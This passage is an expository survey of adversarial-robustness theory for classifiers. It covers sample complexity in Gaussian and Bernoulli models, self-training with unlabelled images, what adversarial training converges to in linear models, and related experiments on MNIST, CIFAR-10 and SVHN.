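Robust networks for MNIST, the standard set of handwritten digits, did much better than those for CIFAR-10, reaching about 90% accuracy under large per-coordinate attacks. To explain the difference, Schmidt and colleagues introduced a second model in which every input coordinate is $+1$ or $-1$, much as every pixel of a scanned digit is nearly black or white. In this Bernoulli model, $\mu$ is a list of $+1$s and $-1$s, and each coordinate of $x$ equals the corresponding coordinate of $y\mu$ with probability $\tfrac12+\tau$.

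When $\tau=0.1$, each coordinate agrees with the label's pattern 60% of the time. With $d=10{,}000$, a linear classifier that uses one signed example as its weights has an average margin of 400 on new inputs, with a standard deviation of about 100, so its error on unperturbed inputs is far below 1%. But its absolute weights sum to 10,000, so a perturbation budget of 0.04 per coordinate cancels the average margin. Even a linear classifier that uses $\mu$ itself has an average margin of only 2,000, which a budget of 0.2 cancels. In general, once $\epsilon$ exceeds $3\tau$, every linear classifier has a robust error of at least 1/6, however much training data it has. For smaller budgets, linear classifiers need a number of examples that grows like $\epsilon^2 d/\log d$. If $\epsilon$ is comparable to $\tau$ and $\tau$ shrinks like $d^{-1/4}$, this number is again about $\sqrt d$, up to a logarithmic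 factor.

The problem goes away if the classifier first replaces each coordinate with its sign, a small nonlinear step that erases any change smaller than 1. The weights learned from one example then have the same error with or without an attack, for every attack budget below 1.

The repaired classifier is still linear in fixed features, though not in the input, because the thresholding does not depend on the data. So in the Bernoulli model, a linear classifier needs the extra examples because it is linear in the input, and a designer can avoid needing them by choosing the right fixed features. In the Gaussian model, no choice of features would help, because the lower bound also covers nonlinear classifiers.

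This distinction carried over to deep networks. Schmidt and colleagues replaced the first layer of an MNIST network with a fixed thresholding layer, and the network needed far fewer training images to reach a given accuracy against PGD attacks. Even with ordinary training, this layer gave nearly the best robustness then known at a perturbation budget of 0.1. It made no significant difference on CIFAR-10, whose pixels take many intermediate values. Mądry and colleagues had already found that adversarially trained MNIST networks learn thresholding filters on their own.

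### Does the cost follow the number of coordinates?

Both models assume a particular distribution. Another approach bounds the gap between training loss and test loss for a whole class of classifiers, using its Rademacher complexity. This quantity measures how well members of the class can fit random labels $s_i=\pm1$ on the training inputs:

$$\mathfrak R=\mathbb E_s\Big[\sup_f\ \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n s_i f(x_i)\Big].$$

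A class of functions that fits random labels well can also fit chance patterns in the training set, so its training loss is a less reliable guide to its test loss. The adversarial version replaces the score $f(x_i)$ with the margin left after the attack.

Yin, Ramchandran and Bartlett (2018), in *Rademacher Complexity for Adversarially Robust Generalization*, calculated it for linear classifiers whose weights have a $p$-norm of at most $W$. Against a per-coordinate budget, the adversarial complexity exceeds the ordinary one by at most

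$$\epsilon W\,\frac{d^{\,1-1/p}}{\sqrt n}.$$

They also proved that the adversarial complexity is never below the ordinary one, nor below a fixed fraction of this extra term. The term comes from the dual norm. The attacker can change the classifier's score by at most $\epsilon\|w\|_1$, and among weights with a $p$-norm of $W$, the largest possible $\|w\|_1$ is $Wd^{1-1/p}$, reached when all the weights have equal magnitude. The extra term therefore grows like $\sqrt d$ if the limit is on Euclidean length ($p=2$), but does not depend on $d$ if the limit is on the sum of absolute weights ($p=1$).

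*Adversarial Learning Guarantees for Linear Hypotheses and Neural Networks* (Awasthi, Frank and Mohri, 2020) extends the result to attacks measured in any $r$-norm. When the weights are bounded in $p$-norm, the dimension factor becomes $d^{\,1-1/r-1/p}$, or 1 if that is larger. The factor is therefore 1 when both the attack and the weights are bounded in Euclidean norm. Dependence on dimension comes from a mismatch between the norm that limits the attacker and the norm that limits the weights.

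These results suggest penalising the sum of absolute weights, which helps when a few coordinates are enough to classify well. If a good classifier has to use all $d$ coordinates about equally, as in the worked Gaussian example, its absolute weights sum to $\sqrt d$ times its Euclidean length. The limit $W$ must then be larger by the same factor, which brings back the dependence on dimension. Yin and colleagues found that the penalty narrowed the gap between robust training and test error for linear classifiers trained on 1,000 MNIST digits, and for a four-layer network attacked with PGD. A narrower gap does not guarantee better robust accuracy, since a heavily penalised model can do equally badly on both sets.

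They also tested the effect of dimension by rescaling the digits to 196, 784 and 3,136 pixels while keeping the Euclidean length of each image fixed. The gap for linear classifiers widened with the number of pixels. But the enlarged images contain no new information, because each pixel of value $a$ becomes four pixels of value $a/2$. To give the same score as before, a classifier needs weights on those four pixels whose absolute values sum to at least twice the original weight. For a linear classifier, adversarial training on the enlarged digits is therefore exactly the original problem with $2\epsilon$ in place of $\epsilon$. The experiment confirms that a stronger attacker widens the gap, but it cannot show that the number of coordinates matters by itself.

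*Tail Geometry and Statistical Efficiency of Adversarial Ramp Fitting* (Wang, Wang and Chen, 2026) studies data in which most coordinates barely vary. A few coordinates contain signal and noise, and $k$ others, the tail, contain only noise of standard deviation $\tau$ (unrelated to the Bernoulli model's $\tau$). The attacker has a Euclidean budget. With unlimited data, the best classifier ignores the tail. With $n$ examples, the squared weight that training mistakenly puts on the tail is proportional to $k\tau^2/n$ when $\tau$ is small. For a given $n$, the harm therefore depends on the tail's total variance, $k\tau^2$, rather than on the number of coordinates alone. A thousand tail coordinates with a standard deviation of 0.01 do about as much harm as one with a standard deviation of 0.32.

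The main comparison is between two learners with the same budget. One minimises a clipped adversarial loss, which is flat for margins that are either clearly wrong or safely right. The other averages the signed examples, as in the Gaussian model. If the tail noise is no larger than the noise in the signal coordinates, the first learner's weights on the tail always have the larger variance, nearly thirty times as large in one nearly low-rank case. The first learner uses only the examples whose margins fall in the sloping part of its loss, and widening that part can reverse the ranking. These results hold in the limit of many examples at a fixed dimension, so they do not replace the $\sqrt d$ rate, but they show that how much irrelevant directions hurt learning depends on their variance and on the choice of loss.

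In September 2026, Hanneke and Shaeiri proved in *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates* that robust learning needs no more examples than standard learning, up to a constant factor, when the guarantee must hold for every distribution. This result seems at first to contradict the Gaussian model. Their bound depends on the VC dimension $v$ of the class, which is the largest number of points that its members can label in every possible way. If some member of the class is perfectly robust, about $v/\alpha$ examples are enough for a robust error of $\alpha$, whatever perturbations the attacker uses. *Bagging Robustly Learns VC Classes with Linear Sample Complexity* (2026) gives the same rate.

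The two results are consistent because they have different baselines. Linear classifiers in $d$ dimensions have a VC dimension of about $d$, so a guarantee that holds for every distribution requires about $d$ examples even without an attacker. On the Gaussian data, standard learning needs one example and robust learning needs about $\sqrt d$, both far below $d$. The gap appears only on distributions where standard learning is unusually easy. Image classification may well be such a case, since networks classify images accurately with far fewer examples than they have parameters.

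The 2026 result also depends on which learner is used. Hanneke and Shaeiri treat adversarial training as choosing the classifier in the class with the lowest robust training error. Earlier work had found a class of VC dimension one on which this method fails, as does every other method that must output a member of the class. Hanneke and Shaeiri instead run adversarial training on many random halves of the data and combine the resulting classifiers by vote. The combined classifier need not belong to the original class, so combining linear classifiers this way generally produces a nonlinear one.

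### When more data widens the gap

In the Gaussian example, more data improves both standard and robust accuracy, but in related models it can widen the performance gap between adversarially trained and ordinary classifiers on unperturbed inputs. Chen, Min and colleagues proved this for Gaussian and Bernoulli data in *More Data Can Expand the Generalization Gap Between Adversarially Robust and Standard Models* (2020).

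Suppose the loss is minus the margin and each weight must lie between $-1$ and $1$. Ordinary training then sets each weight to $+1$ or $-1$, matching the sign of the average of the signed examples in that coordinate. Adversarial training does the same if the average is larger than $\epsilon$ in absolute value, and otherwise sets the weight to 0, because the attacker could more than cancel the coordinate's contribution.

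Suppose the true mean is 0.5, the noise has a standard deviation of 1, and the perturbation budget is 1. With one example, the expected weight is 0.38 under ordinary training and 0.24 under adversarial training. With 4 examples the values are 0.68 and 0.16, and with 16 they are 0.95 and 0.02. When data are scarce, chance fluctuations often push the sample average past the budget, and more often in the right direction than the wrong one. More data reduces these fluctuations, and adversarial training correctly brings the weight close to zero because the budget exceeds the true mean. The classifier therefore loses a coordinate that was useful on unperturbed inputs.

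Min, Chen and Karbasi (2021), in *The Curious Case of Adversarially Robust Models*, distinguished three ranges of attack strength for this kind of loss. Against a weak attacker, more data lowers the robust model's loss on unperturbed inputs. As data is added against a medium attacker, the loss falls, rises and then falls again, while against a strong one it starts rising almost immediately. They also gave a two-dimensional example in which the actual error rate rises with more data, so the harm does not depend on the unusual loss.

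These results concern standard performance, so they are part of the wider question of how much robustness reduces accuracy. More data can still improve robust accuracy, as in the Gaussian example, where the budget of 0.25 is well below the signal of 1 and adversarial training should not discard any coordinate in the long run. Which case applies to images depends on how many useful features are too weak to survive the attack.

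### Robust training on unlabelled images

The Gaussian model led to a practical method. Carmon and colleagues noticed that the extra examples needed for robustness in this model can be unlabelled. A few labelled examples are enough to train a classifier that is accurate but not robust, and that classifier can label the rest.

"Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness" (Carmon et al., 2019) rescales the noise so that $n_0$ labelled examples give a standard error of at most 1/3. A learner with only labelled data then needs roughly $n_0\epsilon^2\sqrt{d/n_0}$ examples for robustness, up to constants and logarithms, where $d$ is the input dimension and $\epsilon$ is the maximum change an adversary can make to each coordinate. The paper's alternative is self-training, which trains a classifier on the labelled data, uses it to label unlabelled data, and then trains a final classifier with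 those labels.

1. Average the $n_0$ signed examples to get a first classifier.
2. Use it to assign a guessed label $\tilde y_i$ to each unlabelled input $\tilde x_i$.
3. Average the products $\tilde y_i\tilde x_i$ to get the final classifier.

If a third of the guesses are wrong, they cancel half of the right ones. The final weights then point along $\tfrac13\mu$ instead of $\mu$, plus noise that shrinks as the unlabelled set grows. Multiplying all the weights by 1/3 changes no prediction, so wrong guesses slow learning but don't change the direction it approaches. Carmon and colleagues proved that, for a large enough dimension, $n_0$ labels and $288\,n_0\epsilon^2\sqrt{d/n_0}$ unlabelled inputs reduce the robust error to 0.1%. Two other groups reached similar conclusions at about the same time. Uesato, Alayrac and colleagues (2019), in *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?*,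 proved that unlabelled data match labelled data up to constant factors in a simple statistical model. Zhai, Cai and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Just Requires More Unlabeled Data*, proved that unlabelled data make robust learning almost as easy as standard learning on a Gaussian mixture.

For deep networks, Carmon and colleagues used the same method but trained the final network with a variant of adversarial training that penalises changes in its predictions when inputs are perturbed within the budget. They added 500,000 unlabelled images to CIFAR-10's 50,000 labelled ones, using a classifier to pick images that looked relevant from the much larger collection CIFAR-10 was drawn from.

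| Training on CIFAR-10 | Standard accuracy | Accuracy under the strongest PGD-type attack tried, budget 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| Robust loss, labelled images only | 84.9% | 55.4% |
| Robust loss, with 500,000 unlabelled images | 89.7% | 62.5% |
| Ordinary loss, with the same unlabelled images | 96.4% | 0% |

The last row shows that extra data does not bring robustness under every training method. In the Gaussian model it would, because averaging more examples is enough. Without the extra images, ordinary training reached about 96.0% standard accuracy, about 11 points above robust training. With them, the gap was about 7 points. More data therefore narrowed the gap at this budget on these images, unlike in the models where it widens the gap.

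The experiments on street-view house numbers (SVHN) test the theory more directly, because that data set includes 531,000 extra images with true labels. At a budget of 4/255, accuracy under PGD was 75.3% without the extra images, 86.0% with the extra images and guessed labels, and 86.4% with the extra images and their true labels. Nearly all of the benefit came from the inputs, as the Gaussian model predicts. On CIFAR-10, Uesato and colleagues likewise used unlabelled images to obtain over 95% of the improvement that the same number of labelled images would have given.

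Self-training should help whenever a first classifier is fairly accurate and robustness mainly requires stable predictions around typical inputs, which was the other reason Carmon and colleagues gave for trying it. Its success therefore does not prove that images resemble Gaussian clouds. But the linear theory suggested that examples were the scarce resource, and adding more improved robustness in networks to which none of the theory's proofs apply. Standard image augmentation, which alters the labelled images instead of adding new ones, brought essentially no gain in robust accuracy.

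### Measured growth with training-set size

Experiments on real images support the prediction that robust accuracy needs more data than standard accuracy. Schmidt and colleagues trained networks on random subsets of MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN and attacked them with 20 steps of PGD. For each subset and attack budget, they kept the best result over several training budgets and network sizes, so that poor settings would not be mistaken for a lack of data. On all three data sets, the networks needed significantly more examples to reach a given accuracy under attack than without it. On SVHN, standard accuracy levelled off well before robust accuracy did.

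No experiment has confirmed the $\epsilon^2\sqrt d$ rate. Schmidt and colleagues plotted accuracy against training-set size but did not estimate how the required size grows with dimension. Error also seems to fall more gradually in practice than in the theory. In the worked Gaussian example, robust error falls from 77% to below 1% as the training set grows from one example to six. On CIFAR-10, Carmon and colleagues got about half of their improvement from the first 100,000 unlabelled images and needed 400,000 more for the other half. They caution that imperfect tuning makes the trend hard to read, but it shows no sudden drop like the one in the Gaussian example.

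Another source of data is a generative model, which produces new images similar to those it was trained on. Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, review studies in which large sets of generated images improve adversarial training and better image quality makes it more efficient. In the CIFAR-10 work they describe, robust accuracy rises with model and dataset size but levels off near 90%, partly because some of the attacked images also fool people.

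Fitting a generator to $n$ examples and then training on its output is a learning algorithm that starts from $n$ examples, so the Gaussian lower bound applies to it in full. A generator trained only on the original training set cannot supply the missing information about $\mu$, so any gain must have another source. The generator's design may favour realistic images, which is prior information that the bound leaves out, or adversarial training may have been using the original examples inefficiently. In either case, the number of examples was not the only limit on robust accuracy.

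Zimmerli and colleagues also measured the effect of scale themselves, on 36 image models whose training sets ranged from 1.2 million to 22 billion images. On average, ten times as much data lowered the success rate of attacks by 3.2 percentage points, or only about 13 points over the whole range. Ten times as many parameters lowered it by 13.4 points. Larger models tended to have larger training sets (correlation 0.59), so neither figure isolates the effect of a single factor. Data quality mattered as well. The most robust model, DINOv2-G, was trained on a curated collection, and attacks on it succeeded 10.3% of the time. Models trained on roughly 155 times as much data were almost as robust.

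These figures are weak evidence for or against the linear theory. The attacks were alterations such as geometric masks, colour changes and artistic renderings, made with no size limit and no access to the model's gradients. Most of the models had not undergone adversarial training. The Gaussian rate concerns the worst perturbation within a fixed budget, so testing it would require varying the budget and the dimension separately and training against the chosen budget each time.

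## What adversarial training converges to in a linear model

The sample-size results don't determine which classifier adversarial training finds. When a linear model has more coordinates than training examples, infinitely many weight vectors usually classify every example correctly, and some resist attack much better than others. A training method's tendency to converge to some of these vectors rather than others is called its implicit bias. Adversarial training of a linear model tends to find classifiers that are robust on the training examples, but these classifiers are not always robust on new ones.

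### The robust margin

Training data are separable if some linear classifier gets every example right. Leaving out the constant $b$ for simplicity, the Euclidean distance from a correctly classified input to the decision boundary is its margin divided by the length of the weights. The robust margin of a classifier is the smallest such distance once the attacker has moved every training example:

$$\rho_\epsilon(w)=\min_i\ \frac{y_i\,(w\cdot x_i)-\epsilon\|w\|_*}{\|w\|_2}.$$

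Under a Euclidean budget, the dual norm is the length of $w$, so the attack reduces each example's distance to the decision boundary by exactly $\epsilon$. The max-margin classifier therefore has the largest robust margin at every budget. Let $\gamma$ denote the distance from its decision boundary to the nearest unperturbed example.

The best classifier under a per-coordinate budget depends on $\epsilon$. Suppose the only training example is $(3,1)$ with label $+1$. Without an attack, the best weights point along $(3,1)$. When $\epsilon = 1$, the attacker can reduce the second coordinate to zero, so the best weights point along $(1,0)$.

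Li, Fang and colleagues (2019), in *Inductive Bias of Gradient Descent based Adversarial Training on Separable Data*, studied which weights gradient descent approaches under the exponential loss $e^{-m}$ of a margin $m$. This loss makes the effect of the attack easy to see, because the attack multiplies every example's loss by the same factor:

$$\frac1n\sum_i e^{-y_i(w\cdot x_i)+\epsilon\|w\|_*}\;=\;e^{\epsilon\|w\|_*}\cdot\frac1n\sum_i e^{-y_i(w\cdot x_i)}.$$

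The log of the adversarial loss is the log of the ordinary loss plus a penalty of $\epsilon\|w\|_*$, and adversarial training minimises this sum. If no classifier can withstand perturbations of size $\epsilon$ on every training example, the penalty eventually outweighs the gain from larger weights, so the minimiser is finite. Li and colleagues show that ordinary training with an explicit penalty on $\|w\|_*$ would find the same minimiser. If some classifier can withstand such perturbations, scaling up its weights always lowers the loss, so the weights grow without limit and only their direction converges. Li and colleagues proved that it converges to the direction with the largest robust margin.

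### How fast the margin grows

Ordinary gradient descent also approaches the max-margin classifier on separable data, but very slowly. *Convergence and Margin of Adversarial Training on Separable Data* (Charles, Wright and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this with a single example, $x=(1,0)$ with label $+1$, and initial weights orthogonal to it, such as $(0,10)$. Ordinary training never changes the second weight, because the example's second coordinate is zero, so the first weight has to reach about 13.3 for the boundary to be 0.8 away from the example. Each step gets smaller as the loss falls, and with the logistic loss and a step size of 1 this takes about 617,000 steps.

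Adversarial training with a Euclidean budget of 0.8 gets there in 10 steps, at weights of about $(5.7,\,4.2)$. The attack moves the example against the current weights, so every update also shrinks the useless second weight. (The general convergence proof requires a smaller step size, which would lengthen both runs by a similar factor.)

The initial weights in this example are unusually bad, but even when training starts from zero, the first step doesn't point in the best direction. Li and colleagues use four examples that, multiplied by their labels, are $(-0.5,1)$, $(0.5,1)$, $(0.75,1)$ and $(2,1)$. The first step from zero points along their sum, $(2.75,\,4)$, which gives a decision boundary only 0.54 from the nearest example. The best direction, $(0,1)$, gives a distance of 1.

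Charles and colleagues explain the speed of adversarial training with a short proof for a simplified method, a variant of the Perceptron algorithm. The method starts at $w=0$ and adds $yx-\epsilon w/\|w\|$ to the weights only when the attack makes the classifier get an example $x$ with label $y$ wrong. Let $w^*$ be the max-margin weights, scaled to length 1, and suppose no example is longer than 1.

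1. Each update raises $w\cdot w^*$ by at least $\gamma-\epsilon$, because $w^*$ classifies every attacked example correctly with at least that much to spare.
2. Each update raises $\|w\|^2$ by at most $(1+\epsilon)^2$, because the classifier was wrong on the attacked example.
3. After $T$ updates, $T(\gamma-\epsilon)\le w\cdot w^*\le\|w\|\le\sqrt T\,(1+\epsilon)$, and therefore

$$T\le\left(\frac{1+\epsilon}{\gamma-\epsilon}\right)^2.$$

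If $\gamma=1$, training takes at most 9 updates with a budget of $\epsilon=0.5$ and at most 361 with $\epsilon=0.9$. When the updates stop, the boundary is at least $\epsilon$ from every example. Charles and colleagues proved a similar bound, polynomial in the number of examples and in $1/(\gamma-\epsilon)$, for adversarial gradient descent on the logistic loss.

Li and colleagues measured the direction of the weights instead. The part of $w$ perpendicular to the max-margin direction stays bounded during training, so $w$ gets closer to that direction only as it gets longer. After $t$ steps, its length is about $\log t/\gamma$ under ordinary training and about $\log t/(\gamma-\epsilon)$ under adversarial training, so the weights grow much faster when the budget $\epsilon$ is very close to $\gamma$.

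| Quantity | Ordinary gradient descent | Adversarial gradient descent | Conditions for the adversarial result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps to reach a distance of $\epsilon$ from every example (Charles and colleagues) | Can be exponentially many | Polynomially many | Logistic loss, Euclidean budget $\epsilon<\gamma$ |
| Error in direction after $T$ steps (Li and colleagues) | About $1/\log T$ | About $1/\sqrt T$, up to logarithms | Exponential loss, Euclidean budget approaching $\gamma$ as $T$ grows |
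| Loss on unperturbed training data after $T$ steps (Li and colleagues) | About $1/T$ | About $e^{-\sqrt T}$, up to logarithms in the exponent | Same as the row above |

To get the $1/\sqrt T$ rate, the trainer must know $\gamma$ in advance and set the budget just below it, with a gap that shrinks roughly as $1/\sqrt T$. With a fixed budget, the same argument again gives an error of order $1/\log T$, but with a smaller constant. For attacks in other norms, Li and colleagues proved only the slow logarithmic rate of convergence to the classifier with the largest robust margin.

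Charles and colleagues found, as expected, that adversarial training quickly moved the boundary to a distance of $\epsilon$ from every example and then slowed down, while ordinary training generally took much longer to reach the same distance. They tested this on synthetic data and on measurements of two iris species.

### Regression: exact fit, shrinkage and zero

In regression, where $y$ is a number to predict, the attacker adds $\epsilon\|w\|_*$ to the absolute error on every example. Ribeiro, Bach and colleagues (2023), in *Regularization properties of adversarially-trained linear regression*, studied the resulting objective:

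$$\frac1n\sum_i\big(|y_i-w\cdot x_i|+\epsilon\|w\|_*\big)^2.$$

Suppose there are two training examples with three coordinates each, $x_1=(1,0,0)$ with $y_1=1$ and $x_2=(0,1,0)$ with $y_2=2$. Any weights of the form $(1,2,c)$ fit both exactly. Under a Euclidean budget, the solution depends on $\epsilon$ as follows:

| Euclidean budget | Weights after adversarial training | Fit to the training data |
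|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | $(1,\ 2,\ 0)$ | Both examples exact |
| 0.65 | $(1,\ 1.67,\ 0)$ | First example exact, second prediction too small |
| 0.75 | $(0,\ 0,\ 0)$ | Both predictions zero |

At the smallest budget, training selects the minimum-norm interpolator, which is the exact fit with the smallest $\|w\|_*$. Ribeiro and colleagues proved that this happens at every budget up to a threshold, and at no larger one, provided the model has more coordinates than examples and no example is a combination of the others. The threshold is

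$$\bar\epsilon=\frac{1}{n\,\max_i|a_i|},$$

where $a$ is the list of coefficients that maximises $\sum_i a_iy_i$ while keeping the size of $\sum_i a_ix_i$, in the attack's norm, at most 1. In the example, $a=(1,2)/\sqrt5$ and the threshold is about 0.56. All the weights become zero once the budget reaches the size of $\sum_i y_ix_i$ divided by $\sum_i|y_i|$, here $\sqrt5/3\approx0.75$.

Adversarial training still fits the data exactly at small budgets because the absolute error has a kink at zero. Moving away from an exact fit immediately raises this error, and when the budget is small enough, shrinking the weights lowers the loss by less than that increase. Ridge regression, which adds a multiple of $\|w\|_2^2$ to the squared error, has no such kink. In the example, any positive ridge penalty shrinks both weights by the same factor, so neither training example is fit exactly. Ridge reaches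 the exact fit only as the penalty goes to zero. In simulations with 60 examples and 200 coordinates, the training error of adversarial training dropped abruptly to zero at the predicted threshold, while that of ridge regression declined gradually.

Between the two thresholds, adversarial training can act like ridge regression or the Lasso, depending on how the budget is measured. Expanding the square gives the ordinary squared error, a term $\epsilon^2\|w\|_*^2$, and a cross term equal to $2\epsilon\|w\|_*$ times the average absolute error. Suppose that every $y_i$ is positive, that each input coordinate averages zero over the data, and that the weights are small enough that no prediction exceeds its target. Each absolute error is then $y_i-w\cdot x_i$, and their average is the average of the $y_i$, whatever the weights are. The objective is therefore the squared error plus an increasing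 function of $\|w\|_*$. Some ridge penalty gives the same solution under a Euclidean budget, and some Lasso penalty, which is proportional to the sum of absolute weights, does so under a per-coordinate budget. On medical records of 442 diabetes patients with 10 variables each, Ribeiro and colleagues found the per-coordinate solutions almost indistinguishable from the Lasso's as they varied the budget and the penalty.

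Adversarial training has a practical advantage over the Lasso. The Lasso penalty with the best guarantee on prediction error grows with the noise in $y$, which the analyst usually does not know. The corresponding per-coordinate budget in adversarial training does not depend on the noise level.

### Alternating attacks and full refits

The fast convergence of adversarial gradient descent depends on taking a small step after each attack. Charles and colleagues also considered instead refitting the classifier after each attack until it is correct on all the original examples and all the adversarial examples so far. This can take a number of rounds exponential in the dimension to reach a useful margin, because a high-dimensional space has room for exponentially many directions that are far apart, and an adversarial example built against one bad classifier may leave most of the others possible.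 This is a worst case, in which the refit picks an unhelpful classifier every time.

In *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games*, Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues (2022) showed that refitting on only the latest attack may never converge. They treat training as a game in which the attacker and the classifier take turns making the best response to each other's last move. Suppose a coordinate has mean $0.01y$ and the per-coordinate budget is 0.02. If its weight is positive, the attacker shifts the mean for the positive class from $0.01$ to $-0.01$, and the refit makes the weight negative or zero. If the weight is negative, the attacker shifts the mean to $0.03$, and the refit makes the weight positive. They proved that the weights never converge when there are enough such weak coordinates, the budget is more than twice their means, and the training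 objective includes a large enough penalty on the weights.

The game nevertheless has a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies where neither side can do better by changing only its own. The attacker shifts the mean of every weak coordinate exactly to zero, and the classifier gives those coordinates no weight. Every equilibrium has the same classifier. A trainer can also avoid the weak coordinates without playing the game, by substituting the dual-norm formula into the loss and minimising the result.

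Balcan and colleagues compared alternating best responses with direct minimisation on synthetic data with 2,000 weak coordinates and one strong coordinate that matches the label 70% of the time. Alternating best responses reached 100% standard accuracy but 0% robust accuracy against exact worst-case perturbations of up to 0.02 per coordinate. Direct minimisation reached about 70% on both measures, the most a classifier can achieve using only the strong coordinate.

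They also trained linear classifiers to separate handwritten 0s from 1s at a per-coordinate budget of 64/255, taking five gradient steps after each attack. By the tenth round, robust accuracy was about 80% with direct minimisation and 20% with alternation. With only one gradient step per attack, the two procedures were about equally robust, but adding a second step lowered the alternating procedure's robust accuracy by 10 percentage points. This fits the convergence results of Charles and colleagues, since taking one gradient step per attack amounts to gradient descent on the worst-case loss, while later steps train against an attack that is already out of date. PGD training of deep networks normally takes one step per attack, so we can infer little about it from this failure.

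### When a larger training budget raises robust error

Even when adversarial training converges to the classifier with the largest robust margin, that classifier can be less robust on new data than one produced by standard training. Clarysse, Hörrmann and Yang (2023) proved this in *Why Adversarial Training Can Hurt Robust Accuracy* for a linear model with fewer examples than dimensions.

Suppose the first coordinate of each input is $6y$ and the other 999 are standard normal noise. The attacker can change only the first coordinate, by less than 6, so a classifier that uses nothing else is always right. But with 50 training examples, the noise also separates the labels by chance, at a distance of about $\sqrt{999/50}\approx4.5$ from the boundary. A classifier that puts weight $a$ on the signal and $b$ on this noise direction, with $a^2+b^2=1$, has a robust margin on the training data of

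$$a\,(6-\epsilon)+4.5\,b,$$

which is largest when $a/b=(6-\epsilon)/4.5$. A larger training budget makes the signal look weaker, so the classifier relies more on the noise, which is useless on new inputs. Against a test attack with a budget of 4, this gives:

| Training budget | Signal weight relative to noise weight | Robust error on new inputs, budget 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary training) | 1.33 | 0.4% |
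| 2 | 0.89 | 4% |
| 4 | 0.44 | 19% |

Clarysse and colleagues proved that robust error rises steadily with the training budget in this model, for every test budget below 6. Adversarial training finds the largest robust margin, but part of that margin comes from chance patterns in the training examples. More examples shrink that part and weaken the rise in robust error.

The result concerns directed attacks, which concentrate on the information that identifies the class. It extends to attacks that limit the sum of absolute changes, but not to the usual attacks, which limit the change to each coordinate separately. An attacker with a per-coordinate limit would also perturb the noise coordinates, so training would penalise the weights on them.

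To test the idea on images, Clarysse and colleagues built a data set of water birds and land birds pasted onto random backgrounds. The attacker could brighten or darken the bird, or blur it as if it were moving, but could not change the background. They fine-tuned a deep network already trained on ImageNet and found the worst-case attack by searching a fine grid of lighting levels, or every blur size. With 20 training images, allowing larger lighting changes during training raised robust error. The network changed its answers under attack slightly less often, but its error on unperturbed images rose by more than this improvement.

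The first version of *Why adversarial training can hurt robust accuracy* (2022) reports that training on lighting attacks hurt robust accuracy with fewer than about 200 images and helped with more. Training on blur hurt slightly with 20 images but helped with 50. On small subsets of CIFAR-10, training against a black 2-by-2-pixel mask also raised robust error, and searching more thoroughly for the worst mask during training raised it further. In catastrophic overfitting, by contrast, a stronger training attack fixes the problem. Adversarial training can therefore hurt robust accuracy in deep networks too, but only when the training set is small and the attack targets the object itself.

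### Exact dynamics of stochastic gradient descent

The results so far mostly describe where training ends or how many steps it needs. Sabelli derived the whole training path for stochastic gradient descent under a Euclidean budget, with normally distributed inputs and a fresh example at every step. In high dimensions the randomness averages out, and quantities such as the adversarial loss follow a predictable curve. With two classes, computing the curve requires a system of differential equations whose size grows with the dimension. For least-squares regression on a single class, two coupled equations are enough, one for the ordinary loss and one for the squared length of the weights.

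Let $R$ be half the mean squared error on unperturbed inputs. The errors are normally distributed, so their mean absolute value is $\sqrt{2/\pi}\,\sqrt{2R}$, and the adversarial loss is

$$R+c\,\|w\|\sqrt{2R}+\tfrac12\epsilon^2\|w\|^2,\qquad c=\epsilon\sqrt{2/\pi}.$$

Let $q=\|w\|/\sqrt{2R}$ be the length of the weights relative to the typical error. Differentiating the adversarial loss gives

$$(1+cq)\,\big(\nabla R+\lambda w\big),\qquad \lambda=\frac{\epsilon^2+c/q}{1+cq}.$$

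The expression in brackets is the gradient of ridge regression with penalty $\lambda$, and the factor in front multiplies the learning rate. Both the penalty and the multiplier change during training. At a budget of 0.5, as $q$ rises from 0.1 to 1 to 10, the penalty falls from 4.1 to 0.46 to 0.06 and the multiplier rises from 1.04 to 1.4 to 5. Adversarial training therefore regularises heavily when the model's error is large relative to the size of its weights, and only lightly once that error becomes relatively small.

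If $q$ settles to a constant, the weights approach the ridge solution for the corresponding penalty. Sabelli proved that $q$ stays bounded but observed convergence only in simulations. In the limit of a very small learning rate, there are again three ranges of budget. Suppose the labels contain no noise and the input coordinates are independent with variance 1. Training recovers the true weights for budgets up to $\sqrt{2/\pi}\approx0.80$ and sets all the weights to zero for budgets of $\sqrt{\pi/2}\approx1.25$ or more. Between these ranges, at a budget of 1, the penalty settles at 1 and every weight is half its true value.

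The learning rate matters more in adversarial training than in ordinary regression. Without an attack or label noise, every example's gradient vanishes at the true weights, so a constant learning rate below a fixed limit keeps bringing the weights closer. Under attack, individual examples still have nonzero gradients at the best weights, so random updates keep moving the weights even there. The largest learning rate that still reduces the distance to the minimiser shrinks to zero near it, so no constant rate guarantees steady descent. This may partly explain why adversarial training of deep networks is unusually sensitive to the learning rate schedule, although the proof covers only linear regression.

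### What a deep network lacks

These proofs rely on convexity and on an exact formula for the worst perturbation, and a deep network has neither. The classification proofs also need the geometry of the data to stay fixed. In the Perceptron argument, every update makes progress towards the same weights $w^*$ because the training examples are fixed and the attacker can perturb each one by at most a known distance. In a deep network, training changes the features, so the examples' positions in feature space, their distances from the boundary and the best separating direction all change.

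Ribeiro and colleagues confirmed their threshold on random nonlinear features, which resemble a network whose first layer is never trained. But their attacker perturbs the features instead of the input, so the dual-norm formula still applies.

Li and colleagues add that the margin of a neural network has no settled definition. They still tested whether adversarial training speeds up learning in networks with one hidden layer, trained to tell handwritten 2s from 9s. When they used 20-step PGD attacks with a Euclidean budget of 2.8 or a per-coordinate budget of 0.1, the loss on unperturbed training images fell faster than under ordinary training. The speed-up shrank as the hidden layer became wider. They suggest that wider networks have larger margins. A fixed budget would then be further below the margin, which would reduce the speed-up, as in the linear theory.

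## Exact error formulas, the accuracy cost of robustness, and model size

The margin results describe the training examples, and the sample-size bounds leave out constants, so neither gives the exact error on new inputs. For linear models on normally distributed inputs, theorists can calculate that error exactly, with or without an attack, in the limit of infinite problem size. These calculations show when robustness must lower standard accuracy and how robustness changes as a model grows.

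### A large training problem in a few numbers

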